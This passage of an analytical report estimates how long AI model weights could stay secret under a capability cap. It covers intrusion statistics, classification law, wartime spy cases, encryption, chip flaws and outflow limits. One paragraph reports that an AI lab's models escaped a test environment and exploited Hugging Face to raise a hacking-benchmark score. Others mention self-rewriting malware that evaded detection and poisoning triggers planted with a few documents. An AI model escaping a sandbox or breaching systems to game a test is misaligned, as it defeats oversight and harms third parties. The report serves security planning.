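Victims also often depend on luck and other people to discover an intrusion. In 2025, they found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, and an outside party told them in 34%. NXP might have taken much longer to find its intruders if the same group hadn't also attacked an airline.

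### Ten years of repeated footholds

Suppose intruders stay for D days, take G days to get back in after their removal, and reach the weights with probability s each time. In T days they gain about T/(D + G) footholds, so the chance that the weights are still secret is

(1 − s)^(T/(D + G)).

If D is BRICKSTORM's 393 days and G is one year, each cycle lasts 758 days, which makes about 4.8 footholds in ten years. If each foothold has a 5% chance of reaching the weights, there is a 78% chance that the weights are still secret after ten years. The 393 days comes from evidence, but the one-year gap and the values of s are illustrative.

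| Chance that a foothold reaches the weights | Still secret after 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 95% | 87% |
| 5% | 88% | 78% | 48% |
| 20% | 58% | 34% | 4% |
| 50% | 19% | 4% | Almost zero |

For a 90% chance over ten years, s could be at most about 2.2%. The intruders in this example are inside the owner's network more than half the time, so nearly all the protection has to come from the barrier between that network and the weights.

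The formula implies, oddly, that faster detection makes secrecy less likely. If defenders found every intruder after 14 days instead of 393, the number of footholds in ten years would rise to 9.6 and the chance of secrecy would fall to 61%, because intruders would start again sooner. That might be right if intruders needed only a single flaw that they could use on the first day. More often, they presumably need time to learn who administers what. Suppose instead that their chance of reaching the weights grows steadily with the time they spend inside, at a rate that still gives 5% over 393 days. The ten-year chance of secrecy is then 89% if defenders find intruders after 122 days and 98% if they do so after 14. Faster detection therefore helps a lot, unless a single flaw is enough to reach the weights from the rest of the network.

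The example also treats the footholds as independent. In practice, intruders keep what they learned last time, including network plans, administrators' names and any passwords the owner forgot to change. If s started at 5% and doubled with each return, four footholds would leave a 41% chance of secrecy instead of 81%. An owner that rebuilt its network after the first intrusion could lower s for all the later ones, but owners don't always do this, and Nortel changed only a few passwords.

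More than one group may be trying to steal the weights. If three groups each ran a campaign like the one in the example, and their chances of success were independent, the chance that the weights stay secret for ten years would fall from 78% to 48%.

### Whether corporate networks are a fair comparison

The biggest weakness of this approach is that the victims mostly had ordinary corporate networks. The intruders took emails, source code and design documents, which are kept on such networks because hundreds of people need them every day. Far fewer people need to handle a weight file directly, so its owner can keep it on a few servers that the office network can't reach. None of the five campaigns is known to have taken anything guarded that closely. An s well below 5% therefore seems achievable for a site built to protect weights.

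Weights seem less likely to stay secret on servers that also answer customers' requests over the internet. Nevo pointed out in 2025 that nobody could be sure the weights wouldn't leak through the connection.

Complete isolation can also fail. The Stuxnet worm reached computers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant that had no internet connection. But Stuxnet only had to damage centrifuges, whereas someone stealing model weights has to get a very large file out.

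The known intrusions at AI companies don't establish how large s is. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, and The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, says this exposed design details of the company's AI systems. In the corporate cases, intruders reached staff discussions, but there is no sign that they accessed the weights.

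Security researchers and AI models, rather than states, carried out the best-known break-ins of 2026. Researchers used Claude to reach OpenAI's private code during security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts one of the world's largest collections of AI models. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes how the models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and exploited a vulnerability while looking for information that would improve their score on a hacking benchmark. OpenAI said that no customer data was compromised. These intruders made little attempt to be as patient as a state campaign, and the companies learned of them soon enough to respond. The cases are evidence that outsiders can get into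 AI companies, but they provide little evidence of how long a careful spy could remain.

The second problem is that published cases include only campaigns that someone discovered and chose to disclose, which makes s look too low. They would omit a state that quietly copied a model and left. Since the first problem makes s look too high, the five campaigns can't give even a rough value for it. They do make it reasonable to assume that a determined state will be inside the owner's ordinary network for much of a long cap.

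AI may also make past intrusions a poor guide to future ones. Lohn, the Georgetown researcher quoted earlier on China's motives, told the US commission that cyber defence relies on many imperfect layers. He thinks this strategy breaks down when an attacker can use AI to keep probing and learn where the holes are. In April 2026 he still considered the danger more hypothetical than real. Kutscher writes that most successful intrusions in 2025 came from basic human and organisational failures.

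Later reports are more worrying. In September, Anthropic said that hackers resembling a known Russian group had used AI to build a system that detected when defences flagged its malware and rewrote the code until they no longer did (The Straits Times, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). The journalists Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security firm CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. They also report that several Chinese developers have since reduced the offensive skills of their new models. That may help against criminals, but it probably won't constrain a state's own hackers, who could ask the developers for an unrestricted version.

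### Relying on a secret already lost

The parties to a cap can at least respond to an intrusion that the owner discovers on the day it happens, but if it goes undetected for a year or more, they might keep relying on the secrecy of weights that have already been stolen.

Inspectors estimating breakout time, for example, would normally assume that a covert project has to train its own model. If the project had already stolen the ceiling model, their estimate would be too long, and they might allow more time to investigate a suspicious site than they had. A government might likewise agree to extend a pause because it wrongly believed its rival had nothing comparable outside the audited data centres.

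The earlier example, with a 5% chance per foothold, works out to a theft rate of about 2.5% a year. If owners learned of each theft 393 days later, then once the cap had run that long, the chance of an undiscovered theft at any given time would be about 2.6%. If they took five years to find out, as may have happened with Volt Typhoon, the chance would be about 12%. If they never found out, the chance would keep growing, reaching 22% after ten years.

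Discovering an intrusion may not reveal whether the weights were stolen. In many BRICKSTORM cases, the intruders had been inside for longer than the victim kept its logs, so Yoder and colleagues often couldn't establish how the intruders got in. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days. Some intruders also delete or alter the logs. Mandiant warns that victims who can't show what an intruder did may have to assume, and disclose, the worst case.

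Under a cap, the worst case is that another government has the model. If an owner found a thirteen-month-old intrusion and had logs for only the last three months, it would have to tell its government that the weights were probably safe but that it couldn't prove it. The government would then have to decide whether to tell the other parties to the cap, one of which might be the thief. An intelligence agency spying on the thief might sometimes find the model, but it might not tell the inspectors, to protect its source.

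Better logging is an inexpensive part of the remedy. Mandiant recommends sending logs immediately to central, long-term storage, where an intruder on the original machine can't erase them, and raising an alarm if they stop arriving. For weights under a cap, it would make sense to keep every record of access to the file for the whole protection period, in storage that the file's administrators can't alter. This wouldn't prevent a theft, but it would make it much more likely that the owner could determine afterwards which copies had left and when, and sometimes that none had.

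Owners would also need to look for intruders without waiting for an alarm. BRICKSTORM ran mainly on network equipment that ordinary security software doesn't monitor, and on devices that companies often leave off their inventories. A purpose-built site with a few kinds of machine and a complete list of them should be much easier to search than the networks in these cases.

### Copying a model through its outputs

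None of this shows how hard China would try to steal weights. The White House seemed to address that on 23 April 2026, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent government departments a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American AI. Some press coverage treated these campaigns as hacking. For example, the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described the culprits as breaking into American networks to extract models.

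The memorandum is about distillation, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) makes clear. A developer that distils a model sends it a great many questions and trains another model on the answers. Many companies do this legitimately with their own models. The campaigns in the memorandum used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and tricks to extract information that the models don't normally output. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a think-tank report, points out that distillation gets around the defences companies have built against weight theft, because it doesn't require access to the weights. The report lists industrial espionage separately.

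Distillation campaigns have grown quickly in scale. CNAS cites Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Straits Times reports that in September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators it linked to Alibaba alone. The same month, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that six Chinese companies had run such campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

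For a cap, distillation is a less serious problem than theft. Kratsios, quoted in Asia Times, wrote that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The copier still has to train its own model, which takes chips and might break the agreement. Distillation also requires continued access to the original model, which someone who has the weights doesn't need. The company being copied receives every question, so it can notice the pattern and close the accounts, though in practice new ones soon replace them.

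Distillation could still help a rival train an equal model sooner, by giving it better training data than it could produce itself. Nobody outside the companies knows how much sooner. CNAS explains that measuring this properly would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, and that outsiders have neither the model nor the data.

The distillation campaigns suggest that Chinese developers want the capabilities of American models and will break the owners' rules to get them. They are weaker evidence that the Chinese state would spend years trying to steal a model's weights. Distillation may even reduce the need for theft, if it works well enough. But if an owner stops distillation by withdrawing its model from the public, theft becomes the main way to get the model's capabilities.

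Lohn calls China's incentives to steal American AI "mixed". China blocks American AI services at its own border, and as of April it had not bought the American chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. In his view, American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, while Chinese companies are trying to spread cheap models that are good enough for most purposes. He cites recruited researchers, smuggled chips and distillation as examples of China acquiring AI, but no case of stolen weights.

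A strict cap would remove some of the reasons for restraint. Chinese developers are only about half a year behind the leaders, so they can offer models that are good enough, but an agreement like the one drafted for MIRI would stop them from training the next ones. A stolen model would then be worth more to China than it is now. Its value would rise less under Plan A, where both countries may train up to the same ceiling.

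Distrust of foreign models would remain under either agreement. Lohn thinks the Chinese government worries that developers could build hidden triggers into their models, and he mentions research in which 250 documents were enough to plant one. A thief who stole a ceiling model could test and retrain it, but could never be sure of having found every trigger. That doubt might delay the model's use in military systems or a secret AI research project. It would matter less to a thief who only wanted the model to find weaknesses in software, since they could check each result.

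The American government has since prepared for threats beyond distillation. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, gives defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with companies to secure the most advanced AI. The help may include threat intelligence, vetting of staff, joint test attacks and better protection for data centres. Participation is voluntary, and the memorandum sets no standard for how long a model has to stay secret.

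## How long governments keep secrets classified, and how long the secrets last

Governments have long set legal time limits on their secrets, mostly of ten to 75 years, which make a cap of five or eleven years seem short. These limits only reflect how long officials want to keep something secret, though, and some of the most closely guarded secrets of the 1940s reached the Soviet Union within about two years.

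### What the law requires

Most American secrets fall under *Executive Order 13526* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2009). An official who classifies something must choose a date or event for declassifying it, based on how long it will stay sensitive. If the official can't settle on an earlier date, the period is ten years, or up to 25 if the information needs longer. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically at the end of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them.

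Agencies can ask to exempt information in nine categories, including code-breaking, active war plans and the technology in current weapons. Most exemptions end after 50 years. The identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay classified for 75 years. An interagency panel must approve any longer period.

The same periods still applied in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-04* (2026) listed the exemptions that each agency may use. Seven organisations, including the CIA, the National Security Agency and the US Mint, may keep some information classified for more than 75 years. Agencies must justify each exemption by describing the damage that early release would do, and the criteria get stricter at 50 and 75 years.

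Nuclear weapons secrets fall under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The act created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to generate energy. This information is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. It stays secret until officials decide that releasing it is safe. Arvin Quist's 1993 handbook on classification, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts online, says documents containing it can stay classified indefinitely. According to Quist, officials don't mark them with a future declassification date because the Atomic Energy Commission thought no practical time limit was possible.

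Under British law, government departments must normally transfer the records they select for preservation to the National Archives by the time the records are 20 years old. The limit was 30 years until Parliament changed it in 2010. A department can keep a record for longer with a minister's approval, and the intelligence agencies keep most of theirs.

The American order wouldn't automatically apply to a company's weights, because it covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Restricted Data has no such limit, so it has interested people who want to restrict AI research. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the Atomic Energy Act, which defines Restricted Data, as a precedent for classifying that research. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also consider classifying AI research a classic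 prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. Weights might therefore be legally easier to classify than the ideas used to train them.

According to Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?*, a model that tells users how to build a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act, even if it pieced the answer together from public sources. The precedent is a 1979 case in which the government stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material.

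### What a classification period means

An official who classifies a document for 25 years is judging how long its disclosure would do harm, not predicting that the secret will last that long. A secret has a 90% chance of lasting 25 years only if the chance of theft is at most about 0.4% a year, and the order doesn't require the official to show that the defences are that good.

The order also keeps information classified after it has leaked. This can make sense because one foreign government may have a document that others lack. But Quist's handbook at FAS acknowledges that the main benefits of classification may have disappeared by then. Quist also thinks that how long information stays classified should depend partly on the chance of an unauthorised disclosure, which the government can influence. By that reasoning, a government could justify a long secrecy period for weights only if it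 also had strong security.

In 1970, a Pentagon advisory task force chaired by the physicist Frederick Seitz (FAS, *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy*) concluded that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years. In its *Memorandum for the Secretary of Defense*, the task force said it was more reasonable to assume that others would know the information within periods as short as one year.

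If "unlikely" means no better than an even chance, the rate of loss is at least 14% a year, and a secret has at most a 22% chance of lasting eleven years. A government that wanted a 90% chance of keeping a secret that long would need a rate about 14 times lower. The task force was judging scientific and technical information in general, so these figures don't apply directly to a file on a few isolated servers. But its members had little reason to exaggerate how badly the Pentagon kept secrets, and they were willing to act on their conclusion, suggesting that the volume of classified scientific and technical information could fall by as much as 90%, partly through shorter classification periods.

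Others can also discover a secret independently. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a method of encryption that didn't require the sender and receiver to share a secret key. Three researchers in the United States published essentially the same method in 1977 without knowing about his work. GCHQ kept Cocks's work classified until 1997, 20 years after the method had become public without a leak. Securing a model's weights would likewise stop being useful once a rival trained an equal model.

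Legal classification periods can also last longer than the danger from disclosure. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, complains in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) that agencies still haven't released important records about the September 2001 attacks as the 25-year deadline approaches. These include the official commission's interviews with senior officials, which the commission itself wanted released. The board blames broader failings in the declassification system, including outdated technology and too little money. Some documents probably stay secret for decades because nobody has had time to review them, so a 25-year classification period is weak evidence that the contents stayed dangerous that long.

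### The plutonium bomb

Historical cases are more useful for estimating how long weights might stay secret, especially when both sides' records later became available. The table gives approximate dates for three secrets. Ultra appears twice because Britain kept it from Germany but not from the Soviet Union.

| Secret | Adversary | How long it lasted | When the owner identified the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
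| Plutonium bomb design | Soviet Union | A few months in 1945 | 1949 |
| Venona, the reading of Soviet telegrams | Soviet Union | Under two years after the first major success | 1950 |
| Ultra, the reading of German ciphers | Germany | More than five years, until the war ended | No leak known |
| Ultra | Soviet Union | About two years | Partly in 1951, more fully in 1964 |

Security at Los Alamos, where American and British scientists designed the first atomic bombs, was much stricter than it is at any AI company. AI Frontiers describes a town that appeared on no map, where families arrived under code names and children went to school behind fences. Most of the thousands of people who worked there knew only their own part of the project, but the laboratory's leaders let scientists discuss the whole problem with one another because they thought it would speed up the work.

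Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, had been passing information to the Soviet Union since 1941. He gave a courier an account of the plutonium bomb in February 1945, around the time the laboratory settled on the design, and a much fuller description in June, six weeks before the first test. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, first approached Soviet officials in October 1944, when he was 19, and also passed on what he knew. Neither man knew about the other, so the Soviets could check one account against the other.

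The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American one. American and British investigators identified Klaus Fuchs around then, more than four years after he had given away the design. He confessed in January 1950. The FBI questioned Theodore Hall, another suspected spy, in 1951 but never charged him, partly because a trial would have exposed the code-breaking that had led to him. An inspector enforcing a capability cap could face the same problem if an ally's intelligence agency knew about a theft of model weights but wouldn't let anyone use the evidence.

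The Americans were also wrong about how much time they had. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The theft was only one reason for the mistake, as the Americans also misjudged how quickly Soviet industry could produce plutonium. But it is still an example of the danger described earlier, in which a government keeps planning around a secret that its rival already has.

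Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building its first atomic bomb. It didn't save more because the bomb design was of little use without plutonium, and the first Soviet reactor able to produce enough of it didn't start until 1948.

The case also gives a rough rate of insider betrayal. Historians now know of four Soviet spies at Los Alamos: Fuchs, Hall, the machinist David Greenglass, and Oscar Seborer, an engineer whom researchers publicly identified only in 2019. If an average of 3,000 people worked there for two years (an assumption for illustration), that is one spy per 1,500 person-years, a higher rate than any of the estimates discussed earlier. At that rate, the chance of no betrayal in ten years would be 88% with 20 people and 26% with 200.

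That rate probably reflects the period. All four sympathised with communism, and the Soviet Union was then an American ally. Staff guarding a model today may feel much less loyalty to a foreign rival, but some might object to the cap itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that some people in AI organisations might release weights because they believe everyone should have access to the technology.

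### Venona

In February 1943, American army code-breakers began working on telegrams that Soviet diplomats and spies had sent to Moscow. The Soviet encryption would have been unbreakable if each page of random numbers had been used only once, but under wartime pressure the people who produced the code books had duplicated some pages. In December 1946, the code-breaker Meredith Gardner read part of a message that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. The programme, later called Venona, led investigators to Fuchs, Hall and many others.

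William Weisband, a linguist who worked alongside the code-breakers, was a Soviet agent and had told Moscow about their progress by 1948. Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer who also worked for the Soviet Union, learned about it through an official briefing in 1949. Moscow therefore knew the secret before the CIA, which wasn't officially briefed until the early 1950s.

American investigators identified Weisband in 1950. They never charged him with espionage, again partly to protect the programme, though he spent a year in prison for ignoring a grand jury summons. The government released the decrypted messages in 1995. By then Moscow had known about the programme for 47 years, so classification had mostly kept it secret from the public.

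Even so, Venona kept producing results until 1980. The Soviet Union could change its codes, but it couldn't recall the telegrams that the Americans had already recorded. The owner of a stolen model likewise couldn't recall the copy.

### Ultra

Ultra was the intelligence that Britain and its allies got from breaking high-level German ciphers, including those of the Enigma machine. Polish mathematicians first broke Enigma in 1932 and shared their methods in 1939. The British began reading wartime messages in January 1940. By early 1945 about 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, and its outstations. Germany never found out, and the wider public learned about Ultra only in 1974.

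A few practices seem to have helped. Most staff saw only a small part of the process and didn't know what the whole produced. Special units delivered the intelligence to commanders and took the messages back afterwards. Commanders generally couldn't act on a message unless the Germans could attribute the result to something else, so the British might send a reconnaissance aircraft to "discover" a convoy they already knew about.

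Germany's mistakes also helped keep the secret. Its officers investigated several suspicious losses and decided each time that their ciphers were safe. In 1944, interrogators questioned a captured Polish officer who knew about the pre-war successes, and he persuaded them that later changes to the machine had ended the code-breaking.

Britain failed to keep Ultra secret from the Soviet Union. John Cairncross worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943 and passed German messages to Moscow, which used them before the battle of Kursk. In 1951 he admitted some contact with Soviet agents, and in 1964 he confessed more fully. Other Soviet agents saw decrypted messages in London, so people outside Bletchley Park could also leak Ultra.

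If Bletchley Park employed an average of 5,000 people for five years (again an assumption), one known betrayal gives a rate of 1 in 25,000 per person per year. At that rate, the chance of no betrayal among 200 people over ten years is 92%, compared with 26% at the Los Alamos rate. The two projects ran during the same war, under allied governments, and the same foreign service tried to recruit spies in both, so such a large difference is another reason to distrust any single estimate of p.

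Ultra was only a partial success by the standard of a cap, which needs secrecy against everyone who could misuse the model. Few people with access to Ultra wanted Germany, an open enemy, to win, but Cairncross could justify leaking to the Soviet Union because it was an ally. The parties to a cap would be partners in an agreement as well as rivals, so an insider might tell themselves that giving the other side the model only makes the agreement fairer.

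These cases are not a random sample. They are famous because they were dramatic, and historians can reconstruct them because old telegrams and Soviet archives later became available. Many other secrets may have lasted for decades because nobody tried very hard to steal them, or may only seem to have lasted because the thieves were never found. These cases therefore can't show how often secrets survive, but they do show that a determined state defeated wartime security several times and that the owners took years to notice.

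### Which kind of secret weights resemble

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats weights and research ideas as the main sensitive information in AI and compares their loss to leaks of nuclear weapon designs. The comparison seems right for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. Such a model could still be dangerous after the cap ends, so its weights might need to stay classified indefinitely, like Restricted Data. The paper describes public release of such weights as potentially much worse than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to use them for biological weapons. A government would therefore have reason to keep guarding the weights even after learning that a rival state had them, as it does with old bomb designs that Moscow got in 1945.

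If a model matters mainly for the lead it gives one country over another, it would be better for secrecy to end at an "event", which American officials can already choose when they classify information. The event might be the day lawful models exceed this one by an agreed amount. The end of the treaty would be a poor choice, because the weights would still be sensitive if the treaty collapsed.

Even when declassification is tied to an event, the order normally limits classification to 25 years, which is plenty for Plan A but might not be enough for a halt lasting decades. One of the nine exemptions covers information that a treaty doesn't allow a government to declassify at 25 years, so the parties to a cap could write a longer period into their agreement.

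Stolen weights can also be put to use sooner than a stolen document. Soviet scientists had to check what Fuchs told them, build reactors, produce plutonium and make the parts, whereas a thief with suitable chips could be using a stolen model within days. Investigators needed more than four years to identify Fuchs, and by then the Soviet Union was only just ready to test a bomb. If they took that long to discover the theft of a model, the thief could have had the full benefit for nearly the whole time. An estimate based on old secrets with slow consequences would therefore overstate how much time a government would have to respond.

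Another difference is that a department can lock an old document in a vault and forget about it, while the weights of a model at the ceiling have to stay on working machines for as long as people want to use the model. In that respect they are most like Ultra, which was worthless unless commanders could act on it. Britain gave commanders the results while very few people understood the method, and an owner can similarly give people a model's answers without access to the file. The comparison is imperfect because Britain gave Ultra to a limited number of trusted commanders, while AI companies want to sell answers to anyone who pays.

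If Ultra had leaked to Germany, the Allies would probably also have found out, because the Germans would have changed their ciphers. The theft of a model might not lead to any such visible change.

Weights should be easier to protect than any of these secrets in one important respect, their size. Weisband and Philby could give away Venona in a sentence, and Fuchs could carry the essentials of the bomb in his head and a few pages of notes. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers, and part of a weight file is probably of little use, so a spy inside an AI developer would need to get a very large file off the site.

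The default American classification period is ten years, twice as long as a five-year cap and a year shorter than an eleven-year one. Both caps are well below 25 years, so no official would find it strange to classify a ceiling model for the whole of either. But the Soviet Union learned the bomb design within months and learned of Venona and Ultra within about two years. Weights with only an even chance of staying secret for two years against a comparable effort would be unlikely to stay secret through either cap. The best reason to expect them to last longer is the size of the file, which helps only if the site can stop large amounts of data from leaving.

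## Whether the defences themselves last: encryption, hardware and limits on outgoing data

A site that can keep weights secret in the first year of a cap may not be able to in the tenth. Someone may break the encryption or find flaws in the chips, and even a slow leak eventually adds up to the whole file. A limit on outgoing data will probably weaken least over time, because the time needed to copy the weights out depends mostly on the file's size and the permitted rate.

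### Encrypted copies that a thief can keep

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key, a short secret number, can read it. A thief who copies an encrypted weight file can't use it at first, but can store it for years in case someone leaks the key or breaks the encryption.

This weakens the best reason to think weights can stay secret, which is their size. Once an encrypted copy has left the site, its secrecy depends only on the key, which is often just 32 bytes long and would fit on a slip of paper.

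Model weights sometimes have to be moved between secure sites. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires owners to move large files between such sites on encrypted drives. If someone stole or copied a drive in transit, its contents would be safe only as long as the key was.

Changing the key doesn't protect a copy that a thief already has, since the old key still opens it, so the owner also has to destroy every copy of the old key. Suppose a thief takes an encrypted file with ten years left on the cap, and the key has a 2% chance of leaking each year. If the owner keeps the same key, the thief has an 18% chance of reading the file before the cap ends. If the owner replaces the key every year and destroys the old one, the chance is at most 2%. But if the owner loses the only key to a model above the legal training limit, the model is lost for good, because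 the owner can't legally train it again.

### Mosca's inequality

The encryption method could also fail. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than ordinary computers, would break the methods most systems use to exchange keys. A thief who had recorded the exchange could then recover the key and decrypt the file. Quantum computers should do much less damage to the methods used to encrypt the file itself, so an owner who delivers keys by hand largely avoids this problem.

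Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to break a common version of RSA, a widely used encryption method, but estimates of the size needed have fallen. In 2019, Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that it would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025, Gidney estimated that it would take fewer than a million.

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether an owner is changing methods soon enough:

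x + y < z.

Here x is how long the information must stay secret, y is how long the owner takes to switch to a quantum-resistant encryption method, and z is how long until someone can break the old one. The switching time counts because anything encrypted on the last day before the switch must stay secret for another x years.

A 2022 presidential memorandum set a goal of reducing the quantum risk to American systems as far as feasible by 2035. The standards agency NIST proposed a draft timetable in 2024 that would phase out the most common vulnerable methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. The table applies Mosca's test to owners who finish switching by the end of 2030 and to those who finish by the end of 2035.

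| Owner finishes switching by the end of | 5 years of secrecy: old method must last until | 11 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2035 | 2041 | 2060 |
| 2035 | 2040 | 2046 | 2065 |

An owner who starts at the beginning of 2027 and finishes at the end of 2035 takes nine years to switch methods. If the model must stay secret for eleven years, x + y is 20 years, so the old method has to last until the end of 2046.

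The test is stricter than necessary for a cap with a fixed end date. Under Plan A, a copy stolen in 2035 has to stay unreadable only until about 2040, so the old encryption method has to last until then, regardless of when the theft happened. Switching early still helps because it leaves fewer copies under the old method.

Plan A might also shorten z. Astral Codex Ten describes millions to billions of AI systems at the level of top human geniuses working on most of the world's problems during the pause. If some of them worked on quantum computing or code-breaking, estimates of z based on today's rate of research would be too long. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, lists an AI system finding an efficient attack on a major encryption method as one example of a threshold for government action.

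Thiergart and colleagues don't require quantum-resistant encryption, and they leave many encryption choices to other government rules and to the owners. Requiring it for weights would probably cost little compared with the rest of an SL5 site. Waiting until 2035 to do so would be odd, since no later change can protect a copy that has already been stolen.

### Chips with flaws found after sale

Encryption protects stored weights, but a server normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Some chips can keep the decrypted weights in a protected area that even the server's administrator can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to do this for AI: building the protection into the AI chip, or extending it from a protected area in the server's ordinary processor.

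Researchers keep finding flaws in these protections after the chips have gone on sale. In October 2025, academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the memory protection of Intel and AMD processors with fairly cheap equipment. One team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, showed that this also undermined the protected mode of Nvidia's AI chips. The processor makers replied that their products weren't designed to resist physical attacks. In January 2026, researchers at the German centre CISPA reported a different flaw in the protected mode of several generations of AMD processors, and AMD released updates for it.

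The 2025 attacks required someone to handle the machine, so they would not have let an outsider read a company's weights over the internet. A site with good guards and a two-person rule would still have stopped most thieves. But the chips were supposed to protect the weights when the guards failed or were disloyal, and that protection turned out to be weaker than buyers might have assumed.

Owners can often fix a flaw in a chip's software with an update, but a flaw in its design may require a new chip, which takes much longer. Thiergart and colleagues say that hardware security features take years to develop and that engineers have to include them before a design goes to manufacture. They also say that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which came after the H100, still rely on the server's processor for some of their protection. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC avoids this dependence, but it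 isn't a product that owners can buy in bulk.

Suppose that flaws which only a new chip can fix appear every five years on average, and that replacing the chips takes three years. The chance of at least one such flaw is 63% during a five-year cap and 89% during an eleven-year cap. In the long run, the owner would spend three years out of every eight relying on chips with a known flaw.

Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100. At that price, replacing 1,000 chips would cost $31 million and replacing 40,000 would cost $1.25 billion. Servers, installation and lost working time would add to that, though an owner who only had to replace the ordinary processors would pay less. An owner might find the larger sum hard to justify to fix a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited.

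Replacing chips under a cap also creates problems for inspectors. Someone could tamper with the thousands of new chips on their way to the site, and a government that wanted covert compute could try to divert the thousands of old ones leaving it. Destroying the old chips in front of inspectors would prevent the diversion.

### Limits on outgoing data

An outflow limit is a ceiling on how much data can leave the place where the weights are kept. If the limit is low enough, an intruder who controls every computer inside still can't send the whole file out before the protection period ends. The highest safe rate is

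file size / protection period.

For a two-terabyte file, the limit is about 63 kilobytes a second for a one-year period and 6.3 for a ten-year period. The last column of the table shows how many copies of the model could share the connection if each sent ten tokens a second, at about four bytes a token.

| Protection period | Highest rate for a 2-terabyte file | Copies that could share it |
|---|---|---|
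| 4 months | 190 kilobytes a second | 4,800 |
| 1 year | 63 kilobytes a second | 1,600 |
| 5 years | 13 kilobytes a second | 320 |
| 10 years | 6.3 kilobytes a second | 160 |
| 11 years | 5.8 kilobytes a second | 140 |
| 30 years | 2.1 kilobytes a second | 53 |

The formula is pessimistic in assuming that a thief could use the whole connection for years without any user noticing that answers had stopped arriving. But an owner can't be sure how much of the file a thief needs, so it would be sensible to set the limit several times lower than the formula allows. The limit also has to cover all the sites that hold the model, so if there are twenty, each should get a twentieth of the total.

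A hardware limit on outgoing data works even if nobody detects the intruder. This matters because state hackers often go unnoticed for a year or more, and most other defences become less reliable the longer they stay. As long as nobody tampers with the device, the limit holds them to the same low rate of data transfer throughout.

The risk depends on the total amount of data that has left since the model was installed. If an owner sets the limit for Finke's five-year agreement and the parties then extend the agreement by two years, two terabytes could already have left by the time of the extension, and a stricter limit wouldn't bring them back. The owner should therefore set the limit for seven years from the start, which means about 9 kilobytes a second instead of 13. For a halt with no end date, no constant rate is low enough. The owner would have to keep tightening the limit so that the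 total never reached the size of the file, or replace the model now and then.

Limits on outgoing data can be looser for larger models. A 20-terabyte file could be allowed ten times the outflow of a 2-terabyte file and still take as long to steal, so the models of the 2030s may be easier to protect in this way than today's.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the connections to Plan A's data centres are so slow that sending the weights out over the network would take decades, and guards search people for USB drives. For a two-terabyte file to take 20 years to send, the connection would have to be limited to about 3 kilobytes a second, enough for about 80 running copies of the model to produce ten tokens a second each. That is hard to reconcile with millions of AI systems that businesses around the world can use. If a million copies each sent out one token a second, that traffic would add up to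 two terabytes in about six days. The file would have to be about 2,500 terabytes to take 20 years to send at that rate.

The claim is more plausible for AI systems that do research inside the data centre and send out only their conclusions. Governments could also let the public use models somewhat below the ceiling and keep the best ones behind a strict limit, though companies would then lose much of the income from their best models.

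Limits on outgoing data do not protect research ideas. Under a cap that relies on these limits, the weights could stay secret for ten years even if the knowledge a rival needs to train an equal model leaks within months.

### What the SL5 draft requires

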